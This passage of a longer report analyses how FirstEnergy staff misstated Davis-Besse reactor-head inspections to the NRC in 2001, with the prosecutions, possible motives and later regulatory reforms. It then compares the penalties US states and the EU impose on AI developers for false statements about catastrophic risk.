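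Prosecutors had two ways to convict a defendant who did not both know the truth and make the false statement himself. Deliberate ignorance applied to someone who vouched for a claim while avoiding the facts. The charges also included section 2 of title 18, which covers a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit the offence. A colleague's honest belief in a false fact does not excuse the person who knowingly supplied it. Siemaszko was guilty under section 2 over the letter of 1 November, although Byrd had written it without consulting him.

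Neither route covers someone who honestly passes on a colleague's mistake. The jury acquitted Cook, who had handled every letter. On 27 August he had told reviewers he was adding a phrase to the first letter to make clear that staff had not been able to inspect the whole head. Prosecutors did not indict Byrd.

The juries that convicted Siemaszko and Geisen reached opposite verdicts on two letters that made the same five statements. Siemaszko's jury convicted him over the letter of 17 October but not the letter of 30 October, while Geisen's jury did the reverse. Siemaszko had signed off only the earlier letter, which may explain his verdict, but Geisen had signed off both.

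Prosecutors could trace knowledge this far because surviving emails and drafts showed who had told whom what. FirstEnergy's sign-off sheets alone would not have been enough. If Goyal had never corrected his colleagues, and Siemaszko had honestly misunderstood the 1996 inspection, the same false claim could have reached the NRC without anyone committing a crime by repeating it. FirstEnergy would still have broken the NRC's accuracy rule, which covers honest mistakes.

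## Did commercial pressure cause the false statements?

Prosecutors had to prove that Geisen and Siemaszko meant to deceive the NRC, but not what made them do it. The usual explanation is commercial: an early shutdown would have been expensive, so staff described past inspections as more thorough than they had been. That explanation depends on four claims:

1. An early shutdown would have cost FirstEnergy a significant amount.
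2. Managers knew this and wanted to avoid it.
3. Their wish influenced the people who described the inspections.
4. Those people would have given a more accurate account if an early shutdown had cost nothing.

Proof that FirstEnergy wanted to avoid the expense of an early shutdown does not show that this motive led to the false statements, because a company can ask a regulator for more time and still describe its inspections honestly.

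### December or April

Moffitt, the plant's director of technical services, gave the fullest account of what managers feared. According to the appeals court's opinion in the NRC's file, he testified at Geisen's trial that there was much discussion of whether to shut down in December or April. Shutting down several months before the end of a fuel cycle would waste usable fuel, and he thought the plant would then run on less than a "full tank of gas" for decades. He also mentioned the cost, doubts about whether new fuel would be available, the radiation dose to workers, the effect of a Christmas outage on morale, and the staff's own confidence.

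Much of that list is not about money. A manager could have wanted to avoid a December outage for the sake of his staff alone. The appeals court, however, wrote that the plant's operator wanted to keep it running until spring "[b]ecause of the costs involved in an early shutdown".

In its agreement with the Department of Justice, FirstEnergy acknowledged that in autumn 2001 plant staff compared an outage starting in January 2002 with the one planned for the end of March. They estimated that the January outage would last 45 days instead of 34 and would cost more, mainly because the company would spend more on replacement power. This is better evidence than Moffitt's recollection six years later, because staff made the estimate during the dispute with the NRC. But the agreement gives no dollar figure and does not identify who saw the estimate.

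The NRC's call on 28 September made an early shutdown a real possibility. Geisen told an NRC investigator that the vice president in charge of the site was "very upset" by the call, which prompted "all sorts of new work activity". Five days later, Geisen told the NRC that staff had inspected 100 per cent of the head.

That sequence fits the commercial explanation, but the call cannot explain the first false letter, because FirstEnergy had already sent it on 4 September. Siemaszko had written his 95 per cent figure even earlier, in August. There was some pressure before the call, since senior managers had asked for Goyal's June memorandum. But the memorandum concerned a shutdown for some reason other than an inspection, so the managers were trying to avoid the extra work and delay of an inspection, not the loss of the last months of the fuel cycle.

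### What an early shutdown would have cost

FirstEnergy had to refuel the reactor either way, so only the difference between the two dates matters. The estimate below assumes that replacement power cost $30 per megawatt-hour, close to the price implied by the $28 million penalty, and that nuclear fuel cost $5 per megawatt-hour. It also assumes a routine outage cost about $60 million, excluding fuel and replacement power. At 882 megawatts, the plant produced 882 × 24 = 21,168 megawatt-hours a day. The NRC gave 30 March as the planned start of the outage, 89 days after the deadline.

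| Extra cost of refuelling in January | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven more days of replacement power | 11 × 21,168 × $30 | $7.0 million |
| Higher winter prices, if power cost $10 more in January | 45 × 21,168 × $10 | $9.5 million |
| Fuel left unburned | 89 × 21,168 × $5 | Up to $9.4 million |
| Shorter benefit from the previous outage (about 21 months' running instead of 24) | $60 million × 3/24 | $7.5 million |

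The four items total about $33 million, or about $15 million without the winter prices and the unburned fuel, which are the least certain. The fuel figure is an upper limit because operators replace only part of the fuel at each outage and can keep using some of the rest.

FirstEnergy would have paid more if the new fuel had not arrived in time, because it would have needed one outage to inspect the nozzles and another to refuel. An additional outage as long and expensive as a routine one would have cost about $82 million, including $60 million for the outage itself and $21.6 million for 34 days of replacement power. An inspection without refuelling should have cost less.

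The $15 million to $33 million equals about 2 to 4 per cent of the parent company's 2004 profit. That is enough for managers to try hard to avoid it, but it did not threaten the company's survival.

### FirstEnergy's explanation

At a public meeting with the NRC on 15 August 2002, FirstEnergy presented the results of its investigation into management failures in a set of slides, FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). A team of employees and consultants, led by Steve Loehlein from the company's Beaver Valley plant, had interviewed more than 120 people and reviewed about 700 documents.

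It concluded that from the mid-1990s managers had focused on production and done only the minimum needed to satisfy regulations, which led staff to accept degraded equipment. Managers became less directly involved, rarely entered the containment building, and relied on subordinates to bring concerns to them. Staff assumed a problem was not serious unless someone proved it was.

The team also found that the company's bonus scheme rewarded production more than safety at senior levels. It listed this among its "other key observations", not among the root causes. The slides give no amounts or conditions for the bonuses and do not connect them to the letters. Siemaszko's $1,000 bonus does not show how the senior bonuses worked or whether they influenced the letters, because he was not a senior manager.

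Lew Myers, FirstEnergy's chief operating officer, told an NRC public meeting that he was personally embarrassed. He said staff had often jumped to a first conclusion that was "in many cases production orientated" (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting*, 2002).

A company's admission of its own faults is usually credible, but this one also suited FirstEnergy. The company wanted permission to restart the plant, and most of the managers on its new organisation chart were new to their jobs. Blaming the previous managers' priorities helped to show that the problem was gone.

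The larger limitation is that the team investigated why staff had failed for years to find the corrosion, not why FirstEnergy gave the NRC a false account in 2001. A focus on production can explain why managers kept postponing the larger openings and let crews leave acid on the head. Those decisions left the plant with a poor inspection record, which FirstEnergy then misdescribed. There is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure contributed indirectly, by helping create the facts that the company later concealed.

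### What outsiders found

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to police itself, reached a similar conclusion. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported in December that someone had leaked INPO's confidential report to the *New York Times*. In it, INPO said the root cause was putting production ahead of safety and warned other utilities that they might have the same problem.

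INPO's finding was not fully independent of FENOC's. FENOC's *Root Cause Analysis Report*, from the earlier technical investigation, lists a senior INPO representative as one of two people who assessed management and decision-making. Still, INPO answered to the whole industry, which had little to gain from a warning that the fault might be widespread.

FirstEnergy also commissioned an independent study as part of its restart plan, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how much attention people give to safety. The consultants found that by April 2003 staff recognised safety as a value, but people at different levels did not accept or understand it consistently. Since many managers had already been replaced, this suggests that the problem went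 beyond a few individuals. But the findings describe the plant some 17 months after the last of the false letters, so they are weak evidence of what the people who wrote them were thinking.

The Inspector General found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely because of FirstEnergy's finances. That finding concerns the regulator's motives, not those of plant staff. The commissioners also rejected most of his report, as Meserve (2003) told him in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*.

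### Explanations that do not need money

Staff had believed for years that the acid came from leaking flanges, and most engineers in the industry thought dry acid would do little harm. Plant staff also expected nozzle cracks to appear at other plants first because Davis-Besse was relatively new, according to NEI Magazine. The NRC told FirstEnergy that this attitude amounted to "complete denial". That attitude was harder to defend by the end of November, when every other reactor of the same make was known to have cracks, according to the NRC's task force.

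GAO wrote that FirstEnergy had asked for the delay "believing that its reactor vessel head was safe". GAO did not evaluate the company's role while the NRC and the Justice Department were investigating it, so this statement was not a finding about whether anyone sincerely held that belief.

A sincere belief that the head was safe does not explain the false counts. Whether the acid came from a flange did not affect whether the camera showed the nozzle underneath it. But the belief could have made exaggerating easier, because an engineer who was sure the nozzles were sound would have seen little danger in telling the NRC that staff had inspected them all. In that case, both sincere belief and commercial pressure would have contributed to the false statements.

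Haste is a better explanation for some of the mistakes. FirstEnergy had 30 days to send its first reply, and Geisen testified that he had no time to prepare before showing the tapes. Haste could explain why FirstEnergy sent the NRC two different totals for 1996 on the same day. It is a less convincing explanation for the claim that staff had seen 65 nozzles that year, because the company maintained that claim for six weeks. Careless counting should produce some numbers that are too low, but FirstEnergy's count was higher than Holmberg's for all three inspections.

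Divided responsibility for the letters made errors harder to catch. This helps explain why a false claim went uncorrected, but not why Siemaszko's first draft said 95 per cent.

Siemaszko had a personal reason to exaggerate, because he had run the 2000 inspection and an honest count would have shown how little of the head it covered. He would have had that reason even if an early shutdown had cost the company nothing.

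Staff had also exaggerated in their records of the 2000 cleaning, more than a year before the NRC set its deadline. Pressure to restart on schedule may have contributed then, so these records are consistent with the broad claim that production pressure led staff to exaggerate. But they count against the narrower claim that staff exaggerated in 2001 because of what an early shutdown would cost.

### Why did other operators inspect in time?

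Of the 13 reactors that were cracked or highly susceptible to cracking, all but Davis-Besse and Donald C. Cook 2 had an inspection by the deadline or a plan for one. Every operator loses money when it shuts down a reactor, so outage costs alone cannot explain why FirstEnergy behaved differently.

The timing of refueling outages may partly explain FirstEnergy's resistance. Utilities usually refuel in spring or autumn, when demand for electricity is low. An operator with an outage already planned for autumn 2001 could inspect the head at little extra cost, while FirstEnergy would have had to bring its outage forward by three months. The fair comparison is with other operators that had to shut down early. If several of them did so without objecting, cost becomes a weaker explanation for FirstEnergy's resistance.

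Cook 2's operator argued for more time on different grounds, citing the reactor's month-long shutdown that autumn. If the operator described past inspections accurately, its request is an example of a company seeking a delay honestly.

Davis-Besse also had a worse record to report, because access to the head was poor and acid had been left there in 2000. An operator with a clear recent view of its nozzles could have argued for a delay without exaggerating. FirstEnergy had an expensive deadline and a record that did not support its case, which together explain the false statements better than either does alone.

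The comparison shows which operators inspected on time but not which ones told the truth. The NRC checked Davis-Besse's inspection tapes against its letters because workers had found a hole in the reactor head. Without a similar check at the other plants, nobody can say whether FirstEnergy's exaggerations were unusual.

### Drift without a decision

The official reports describe a focus on production as a choice managers made, but accident researchers have described how an organisation can develop such a focus without anyone choosing it.

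The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had gradually come to accept damage to the rocket's seals because earlier flights had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Davis-Besse followed a similar pattern. Staff left some acid on the reactor head in 1996 and more in 1998, and the plant ran without an accident each time. FirstEnergy's investigators also found that the rules on which problems needed a detailed safety analysis had loosened over the years, until staff no longer applied them to the air coolers, the clogged filters or the acid on the head.

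Vaughan's idea provides a possible innocent explanation for the September letter. After years of looking through small holes at whatever they could see, staff may have come to call that an inspection without noticing how little it covered. But Goyal did notice, and he objected to the drafts. The idea also explains the October letters poorly, because in them FirstEnergy gave specific numbers that anyone could check against the tapes.

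Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes organisations towards the limits of safe operation in small steps, each of which seems sensible to the person taking it. On this view, cost can influence what engineers do even if no manager mentions it. That makes the commercial explanation more plausible but harder to test, because a lack of incriminating emails would no longer count against it.

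### What would settle the question

FirstEnergy's admissions prove that staff expected an early shutdown to cost more, and together with Moffitt's testimony they leave little doubt that managers wanted to avoid it. The company also accepted that the Department of Justice could prove employees had made false representations "in the course of attempting to persuade" the NRC that the plant could safely run past December. The false statements were therefore part of the effort to delay the shutdown, whatever each person's motive for making them.

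The claim that managers' wishes influenced the engineers' words is an inference. The closest thing to direct evidence is Siemaszko's remark to Goyal in October 2002 that "Licensing wanted 100 percent", which suggests that colleagues wanted a particular number. But he did not mention cost, and he was proposing a false story at the time.

The June 2001 memorandum also supports the inference. Goyal and Geisen both signed off on the September letter, although it left out the obstacle they had acknowledged in June. A wish to persuade the NRC explains the omission more easily than confusion about the facts does, although that wish need not have been about money.

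Commercial pressure probably contributed to the October claims, which FirstEnergy made after managers had taken over communications with the NRC and the agency had threatened to order a shutdown. It is a weaker explanation for the September letter. Nobody has shown that staff would have told the truth if an early shutdown had cost nothing, and the exaggerated records from 2000 are a reason to doubt that they would have.

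Several kinds of evidence would help to separate cost from the other causes:

- the autumn 2001 cost estimate, with the names of the people who received it
- the terms of managers' bonuses for 2001, especially whether they depended on running the plant to the end of its fuel cycle
- messages between managers and engineers from 28 September to 17 October about how many nozzles staff had seen
- other operators' replies to the bulletin, checked against their own inspection tapes

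The other operators' replies would provide the best test of whether commercial pressure caused the false statements. Operators with an outage already due that autumn had little to lose by describing their past inspections honestly. If they exaggerated as much as FirstEnergy did, the cost of an early shutdown was probably not the main reason for FirstEnergy's false statements. If only operators facing an early shutdown exaggerated, the commercial explanation would be much stronger.

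## What changed afterwards, and did it work?

After 2002 the NRC made it much harder for a cracked nozzle to go unnoticed. In 2010 an inspection that the agency required found cracks in Davis-Besse's replacement head before they seriously damaged the steel. The NRC did less to ensure that operators told it everything it needed to know, and in 2007 it again had to ask FirstEnergy why it had received information so late.

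### Two years shut down

The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut with a confirmatory action letter and placed it under a procedure for plants that had shut down because of poor performance. Under this procedure, a special panel oversees the plant, and the operator must meet set criteria before restarting it. In June 2002, FirstEnergy began carrying out its recovery plan, which included a new reactor head. By August it had also replaced many of its managers.

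Safety culture was one of the last matters the NRC settled. According to GAO, inspectors checked whether FirstEnergy had correctly identified why its safety culture had declined, had acted on the causes, and could tell whether its actions worked. In December 2003 the NRC noted significant improvements but doubted that they would last. In a company survey the month before, about 17 per cent of employees and contractors had said that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. This was an uncomfortable result after they had been told for 20 months that production no longer came first, though it is hard to know whether the figure is high without the same survey from other plants.

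The NRC allowed the restart in early 2004 (its digest dates the order to February, while GAO dates the approval to March). For the next five years, FirstEnergy had to hire outside organisations to assess the plant's operations annually. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, revised in December 2024, reports 20 of these assessments, or about four a year. FirstEnergy chose and paid the assessors, which limited their independence, but the NRC reviewed their work and continued its own extra inspections through 2009. That year, the NRC accepted that the company had met the order's conditions.

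### What the NRC changed

The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations on 30 September 2002. Senior managers endorsed all but two of them that November, according to the NRC's web page *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The table shows which failures the main changes addressed.

| Failure before 2002 | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff looked for leaks with a camera and could not see many of the nozzles | From February 2003, operators of susceptible plants had to inspect the head's surface and also test the nozzles by methods that find cracks before they leak |
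| Inspectors did not recognise the signs of corrosion | Online training on boric acid and nozzle cracking, and on keeping a questioning attitude |
| The NRC did not connect what it knew from other plants | A central office to collect operating experience, with a daily meeting to screen new reports |
| Faults stayed unresolved for years | Inspectors review all of an operator's reports on plant conditions and look back five years for recurring problems |
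| Nobody checked whether operators kept their promises | An audit of a sample of each operator's commitments every three years |
| Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for almost a year | A minimum of 90 per cent coverage for resident inspectors' posts |

The new head inspections were the most important change. In 2001 the NRC had asked operators what they had seen and when they would look again, but now it ordered inspections and specified the methods. Ultrasonic tests also made the agency less dependent on an engineer's judgement of a blurred picture, which FirstEnergy had misreported. Operators still ran the tests and reported the results, but the NRC told its inspectors how to oversee them.

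The task force also recommended stronger guidance on verifying what operators tell the agency. That came closest to addressing the false letters themselves.

Many of the other changes required staff time that the NRC may not have had. GAO reported that by March 2004 the agency had completed 21 recommendations and expected to finish 17 more that year. (GAO's total was also 51, because it left out the two rejected recommendations and split two others into four.) It estimated that the closer inspections would take at least 200 extra hours per reactor each year, but total inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The NRC had budgeted for three more people to run the operating experience programme. An earlier office with a similar job had employed about 33 people before the agency disbanded it in 1999, though that office hadn't flagged boric acid as a serious problem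 either.

The task force wanted better methods of estimating the risk from passive components, which are parts without moving machinery, such as the reactor vessel. The NRC postponed this work indefinitely for lack of resources. The work bore directly on the agency's 2001 decision, because its risk estimate had left out corrosion of the reactor head, a passive component.

The two rejected recommendations also concerned weaknesses that had mattered at Davis-Besse. One was for the NRC to review how operators weigh economic factors when they decide on inspections and repairs. The other was to let staff review important industry reports that nobody had formally submitted, such as the corrosion tests they had not considered in 2001. Managers rejected both, saying that existing procedures already served the same purpose. That reason is hard to accept for the second recommendation, since the existing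 procedure had just failed.

### What the NRC refused to do

GAO made five recommendations in May 2004, and the NRC refused two. The NRC would not write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, because it considered its existing rules sufficient. GAO replied that under those rules different staff could reach very different decisions from the same facts.

The NRC also refused GAO's call for a method of assessing safety culture at every plant, which was meant to give early warning of decline. The NRC said that such assessments were subjective and that examining an operator's organisation came close to managing it. In 1998 its commissioners had decided to infer the quality of a plant's management from inspection results instead.

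GAO argued that inspection results reveal a weak safety culture too late, because it may not produce a clear violation until the damage is serious. Inspectors reviewing how a plant handled its problems examined only three to six issues a year in depth, out of potentially thousands, and chose those that already looked important. Worker complaints were not a reliable signal either. Between 1997 and 2001 the NRC received 10 allegations from people at Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 31 at other plants. The low number could have meant that workers were content or that they did not feel free to complain.

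Regulators in Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom were already assessing safety culture or reviewing operators' own assessments, and the NRC had just done so at Davis-Besse before allowing the restart. The NRC's concern about subjectivity was reasonable, but if it could judge safety culture well enough to decide whether a plant should reopen, it is unclear why it could not do the same while a plant was running.

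The NRC later moved towards GAO's position. In its 2014 digest, it wrote that it had taken significant steps to detect weak safety culture through its inspections and performance assessments. Neither the digest nor the later backgrounder mentions new guidance on shutdown decisions.

GAO also doubted that the reforms would last. Earlier NRC task forces, set up after problems at the South Texas, Millstone and Indian Point 2 plants, had already found weaknesses in how the agency trained inspectors and shared information. NRC officials agreed that they needed a way to track whether such reforms worked over the long term, but in 2004 they had no plans to create one.

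### The insurance report

FirstEnergy claimed $200 million from its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), for the damage to the head, the Toledo Blade (2007) reported. NEIL disputed the claim, and the two went to private arbitration.

The policy covered only "a sudden and fortuitous event" that nobody could have foreseen. NEIL argued that the damage was foreseeable because FirstEnergy had wilfully broken its own corrosion rules. To support its case, FirstEnergy commissioned a report from two consulting firms, Exponent Failure Analysis Associates and Altran Solutions. They concluded that the large cavity might have formed as little as four months after substantial leakage began. In its 2002 investigation, FirstEnergy had estimated that the leak had lasted six to eight years.

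The faster timeline helped the insurance claim but made the delay FirstEnergy had won in 2001 look worse. Four months before the shutdown on 16 February 2002 was mid-October 2001. If the cavity was still growing when the plant shut down, much of it could have formed while the company was persuading the NRC to wait, and an inspection on 31 December might have found a much smaller hole.

*Response to Demand for Information* (Hagan, 2007), a sworn letter to the NRC from FirstEnergy's president at the time, describes how the company handled Exponent's report. On 5 December 2006, a small group that included several senior managers received sections of a draft. Some reviewers noticed that its timeline was much shorter than the company's own, and executives asked whether this had implications for safety. The company's lawyers passed on Exponent's view that it did not, because the NRC's new inspections,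 had they existed in 2000, would have found the cracks before a cavity formed. That explanation was in the draft but not in the final report, which FirstEnergy gave to NEIL on 18 December.

FirstEnergy told the NRC about the report only after its insurer, NEIL, raised the question of safety. On 23 February 2007 NEIL wrote that if the report's theory was right, a reactor head might corrode badly in less than one fuel cycle, between two inspections. FirstEnergy informed the NRC the same day and gave it the report on 20 March, three months after giving it to NEIL. The NRC later wrote that it had asked for the copy.

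### Which account did FirstEnergy believe?

On 2 April the NRC asked FirstEnergy to explain how the new report differed from its 2002 findings. According to the NRC's *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2007), the order that ended the dispute, FirstEnergy replied on 2 May that the Exponent report "more accurately characterizes the time line" of the damage, but admitted that it had not evaluated all of Exponent's assumptions. FirstEnergy did not explain in detail how the report fitted with what staff had observed at the plant.

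The NRC then used a stronger power to require FirstEnergy to explain what it had done after receiving the report. The agency's *Demand for Information* (2007), dated 14 May, went to Anthony Alexander, the company's chief executive.

Hagan backed away from the May letter in his reply of 13 June. He wrote that the 2002 investigation remained the company's position, and that proper use of the company's corrosion programme would have revealed leaking nozzles before the 2000 outage. He added that the May letter might have given the wrong impression because it had concentrated on Exponent's technical analysis. He accepted that FirstEnergy should have told the NRC earlier, but maintained that no rule had required it to.

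He was probably right, because the company had to report only what it saw as having a significant safety implication, and its managers had seen none. The NRC's staff also decided in May that the current inspections would catch cracks in time even if Exponent was right. But the staff could not have assessed the report without knowing it existed, and the rule left the first judgement to a company that was using the report to seek $200 million.

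The NRC closed this gap for one company. On 15 August 2007, with FirstEnergy's consent, it issued an order with seven requirements:

1. Train selected staff, including some at the parent company, to recognise and pass on information that might matter to the NRC.
2. Have an outside consultant check the results in January 2008, and repeat the check a year later.
3. Set up a formal process for screening technical reports written for commercial disputes.
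4. Review the procedures for writing to the NRC.
5. Describe the episode to other operators.
6. Investigate its root cause.
7. Keep temporary safeguards in place until the new procedures were ready.

The order imposed no fine. In its press release, the NRC (2007) described the order's purpose as "prompt sharing of information". It treated the affair as a failure of communication and did not accuse FirstEnergy of lying. That seems fair on the facts in the order, although, surprisingly, managers who had dealt with the consequences of the 2001 letters needed a formal procedure to recognize that the NRC would want to see this report.

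### An assessment the NRC did not read

One member of the NRC's staff thought the agency had let FirstEnergy off too lightly. On 2 April, the NRC had asked FirstEnergy for "any assessments or interpretations" of the Exponent report that others had given the company. Four days earlier, FirstEnergy had received a draft assessment from Hub Miller, a consultant. Miller thought the report did not undermine the decision to restart the plant, but he called it a close question whether FirstEnergy should formally update its 2002 account to the NRC. FirstEnergy left his assessment out of its May reply and did not quote it until June.

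The staff member, who was helping prosecutors with the criminal case, argued that the May reply was incomplete and broke the NRC's accuracy rule. An internal board rejected this in July 2007. The staff member appealed through the agency's procedure for differing professional opinions, and three NRC officials reviewed the case. Their *Differing Professional Opinion Panel Report* (Boland, Reynolds and Starkey, 2009) also found no violation. The NRC had wanted a technical assessment, but Miller's paper was not one and was still a draft in May. It would not have changed any decision, because the agency had already concluded that its inspections were adequate.

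The last reason is the strongest, since the rule covers only material information. The first is weaker because the NRC had asked for "any" assessment, and an operator should not have to guess that it meant only technical ones.

Boland and colleagues were more critical of how the NRC had handled the complaint. Neither the board that rejected it nor the branch chief who advised the board had read Miller's paper. The branch chief relied on a summary by the plant's senior resident inspector. When the staff member objected, the complaint went to a second board meeting in February 2008, but nobody could later establish whether the board had discussed it. The NRC had repeated, in a smaller matter, its mistake from 2001, when its staff accepted FirstEnergy's selection from the inspection tapes instead of studying all of them.

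### Cracks in the replacement head

The best test of the new inspections came at Davis-Besse itself, after the plant shut down for refuelling on 28 February 2010. Staff examined every nozzle visually and with ultrasound, as the NRC required, and found flaws in 24, compared with five cracked nozzles in 2002. The head had small amounts of boric acid on it, but its steel was sound.

The flaws were consistent with the same type of cracking as before, but they had appeared unusually fast, after the plant had been running again for only about six years. FirstEnergy estimated that the crack that led to the cavity in the original head had started around 1990, about 13 years after the plant received its licence. The NRC attributed the early cracking in the replacement head largely to the head running slightly hotter than expected, and thought the metal's poor structure had probably contributed. A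 special inspection team agreed that FirstEnergy could return the head to service, but the agency required the company to replace it in 2011.

This is good evidence that the inspections worked. Staff could see the whole head, and because ultrasound tested the nozzles directly, they did not have to decide whether a patch of acid came from a flange or a nozzle. But FirstEnergy had replaced the damaged head without removing the cause of the cracking, and without the required tests the new head could have corroded too.

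### The rest of the fleet

According to the NRC, many other operators went beyond the required inspections and installed new heads made with alloys that resist cracking better. That probably did more to prevent another cavity than any change in oversight, because it made the heads less likely to crack instead of relying on people to notice the damage. GAO had already judged in 2004 that severe head corrosion was unlikely to recur soon at an American plant, and was more worried about a different fault that nobody was looking for.

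It is much harder to tell whether operators became more truthful. Neither of the NRC's later accounts of its reforms compares the number of false or incomplete statements before and after 2002. Even a drop in that number could mean either more honesty or fewer checks. A better measure would be to regularly check a random sample of operators' letters against the recordings and records behind them.

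### The plant in 2026

FirstEnergy no longer runs Davis-Besse. In July 2021 the company admitted that it had conspired to pay public officials for political favours and agreed to pay $230 million under a second deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*. Nuclear News' *FirstEnergy charged with fraud, agrees to $230 million fine* (2021) reports that the scheme was meant to secure state subsidies for Davis-Besse and the Perry plant.

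The current owner is Vistra, a Texas power company that agreed to buy both plants in 2023. In January, Vistra (2026) announced that it would sell their output to Meta for 20 years. Davis-Besse's licence runs to 2037, and Vistra plans to seek another 20 years and to raise the output of Davis-Besse and two other plants by a combined 433 megawatts. The Department of Energy has offered a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion for the work, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE announces $4.2B investment to boost nuclear power in Pennsylvania and Ohio*. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said the sale to Meta would bring in enough revenue to pay for the upgrades and repay the loan, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Feds announce big loan for expansion of Perry nuclear plant*. Davis-Besse's owner therefore still has a strong financial reason to keep it running.

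The NRC is re-examining its requirements and has approved a reduced programme of routine inspections. This need not weaken operators' duty to test the nozzles. The agency first imposed that duty by order and then began moving it into its permanent regulations, so removing it would require a rule change. The re-examination could lead to one, but fewer routine inspections alone would not. The work NRC staff do in person is more vulnerable to cuts, especially searching years of condition reports for recurring faults. At Davis-Besse before 2002, that search would have found the rust-coloured acid.

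## What happens to an AI developer that gives a government a false safety report?

FirstEnergy had to answer the NRC completely and accurately, and its engineers risked prison for lying. AI developers in the United States have weaker duties, most of them under state law. As of December 2026, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a misleading answer to a formal request.

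### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

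*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

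A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The summaries sent to the office are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office must review reports of serious incidents, but the Act does not require it to review these summaries.

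SB 53 bans a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. The rule is stricter than the federal false-statement crime, which requires the speaker to know the statement is false, but more lenient than the NRC's accuracy rule, which even a reasonable mistake can breach.

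Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, although part of the ban applies to smaller ones too.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final Act does not require these audits.

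### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's start date.

The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. Large developers will send confidential summaries of internal risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

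The original RAISE Act banned knowingly false or misleading "statements or omissions", according to the National Law Review. The amended ban does not mention knowledge, which makes careless falsehoods easier to punish. It also does not mention omissions, which may help a developer that leaves a failed test out of its report, although the omission could still make the report misleading.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later one from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance reference guide, confirms that these penalties cover false statements.

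Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with the same ban, exception and maximum penalties. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The ban on false statements has no separate starting date, so it should apply from then.

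The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the Senate passed and the House apparently left unamended, sets out the details of the audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state.

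### Fines in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rule on answering formal requests is closer to the NRC's because it covers incomplete as well as false information. Article 91 of the Act allows the European Commission to request information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

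The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under the Act's timetable, it could begin imposing fines on 2 August 2026.

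The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93. A provider that refuses risks the same fines.

Giving misleading information to national authorities, or to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024).

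### When a lie becomes a federal crime

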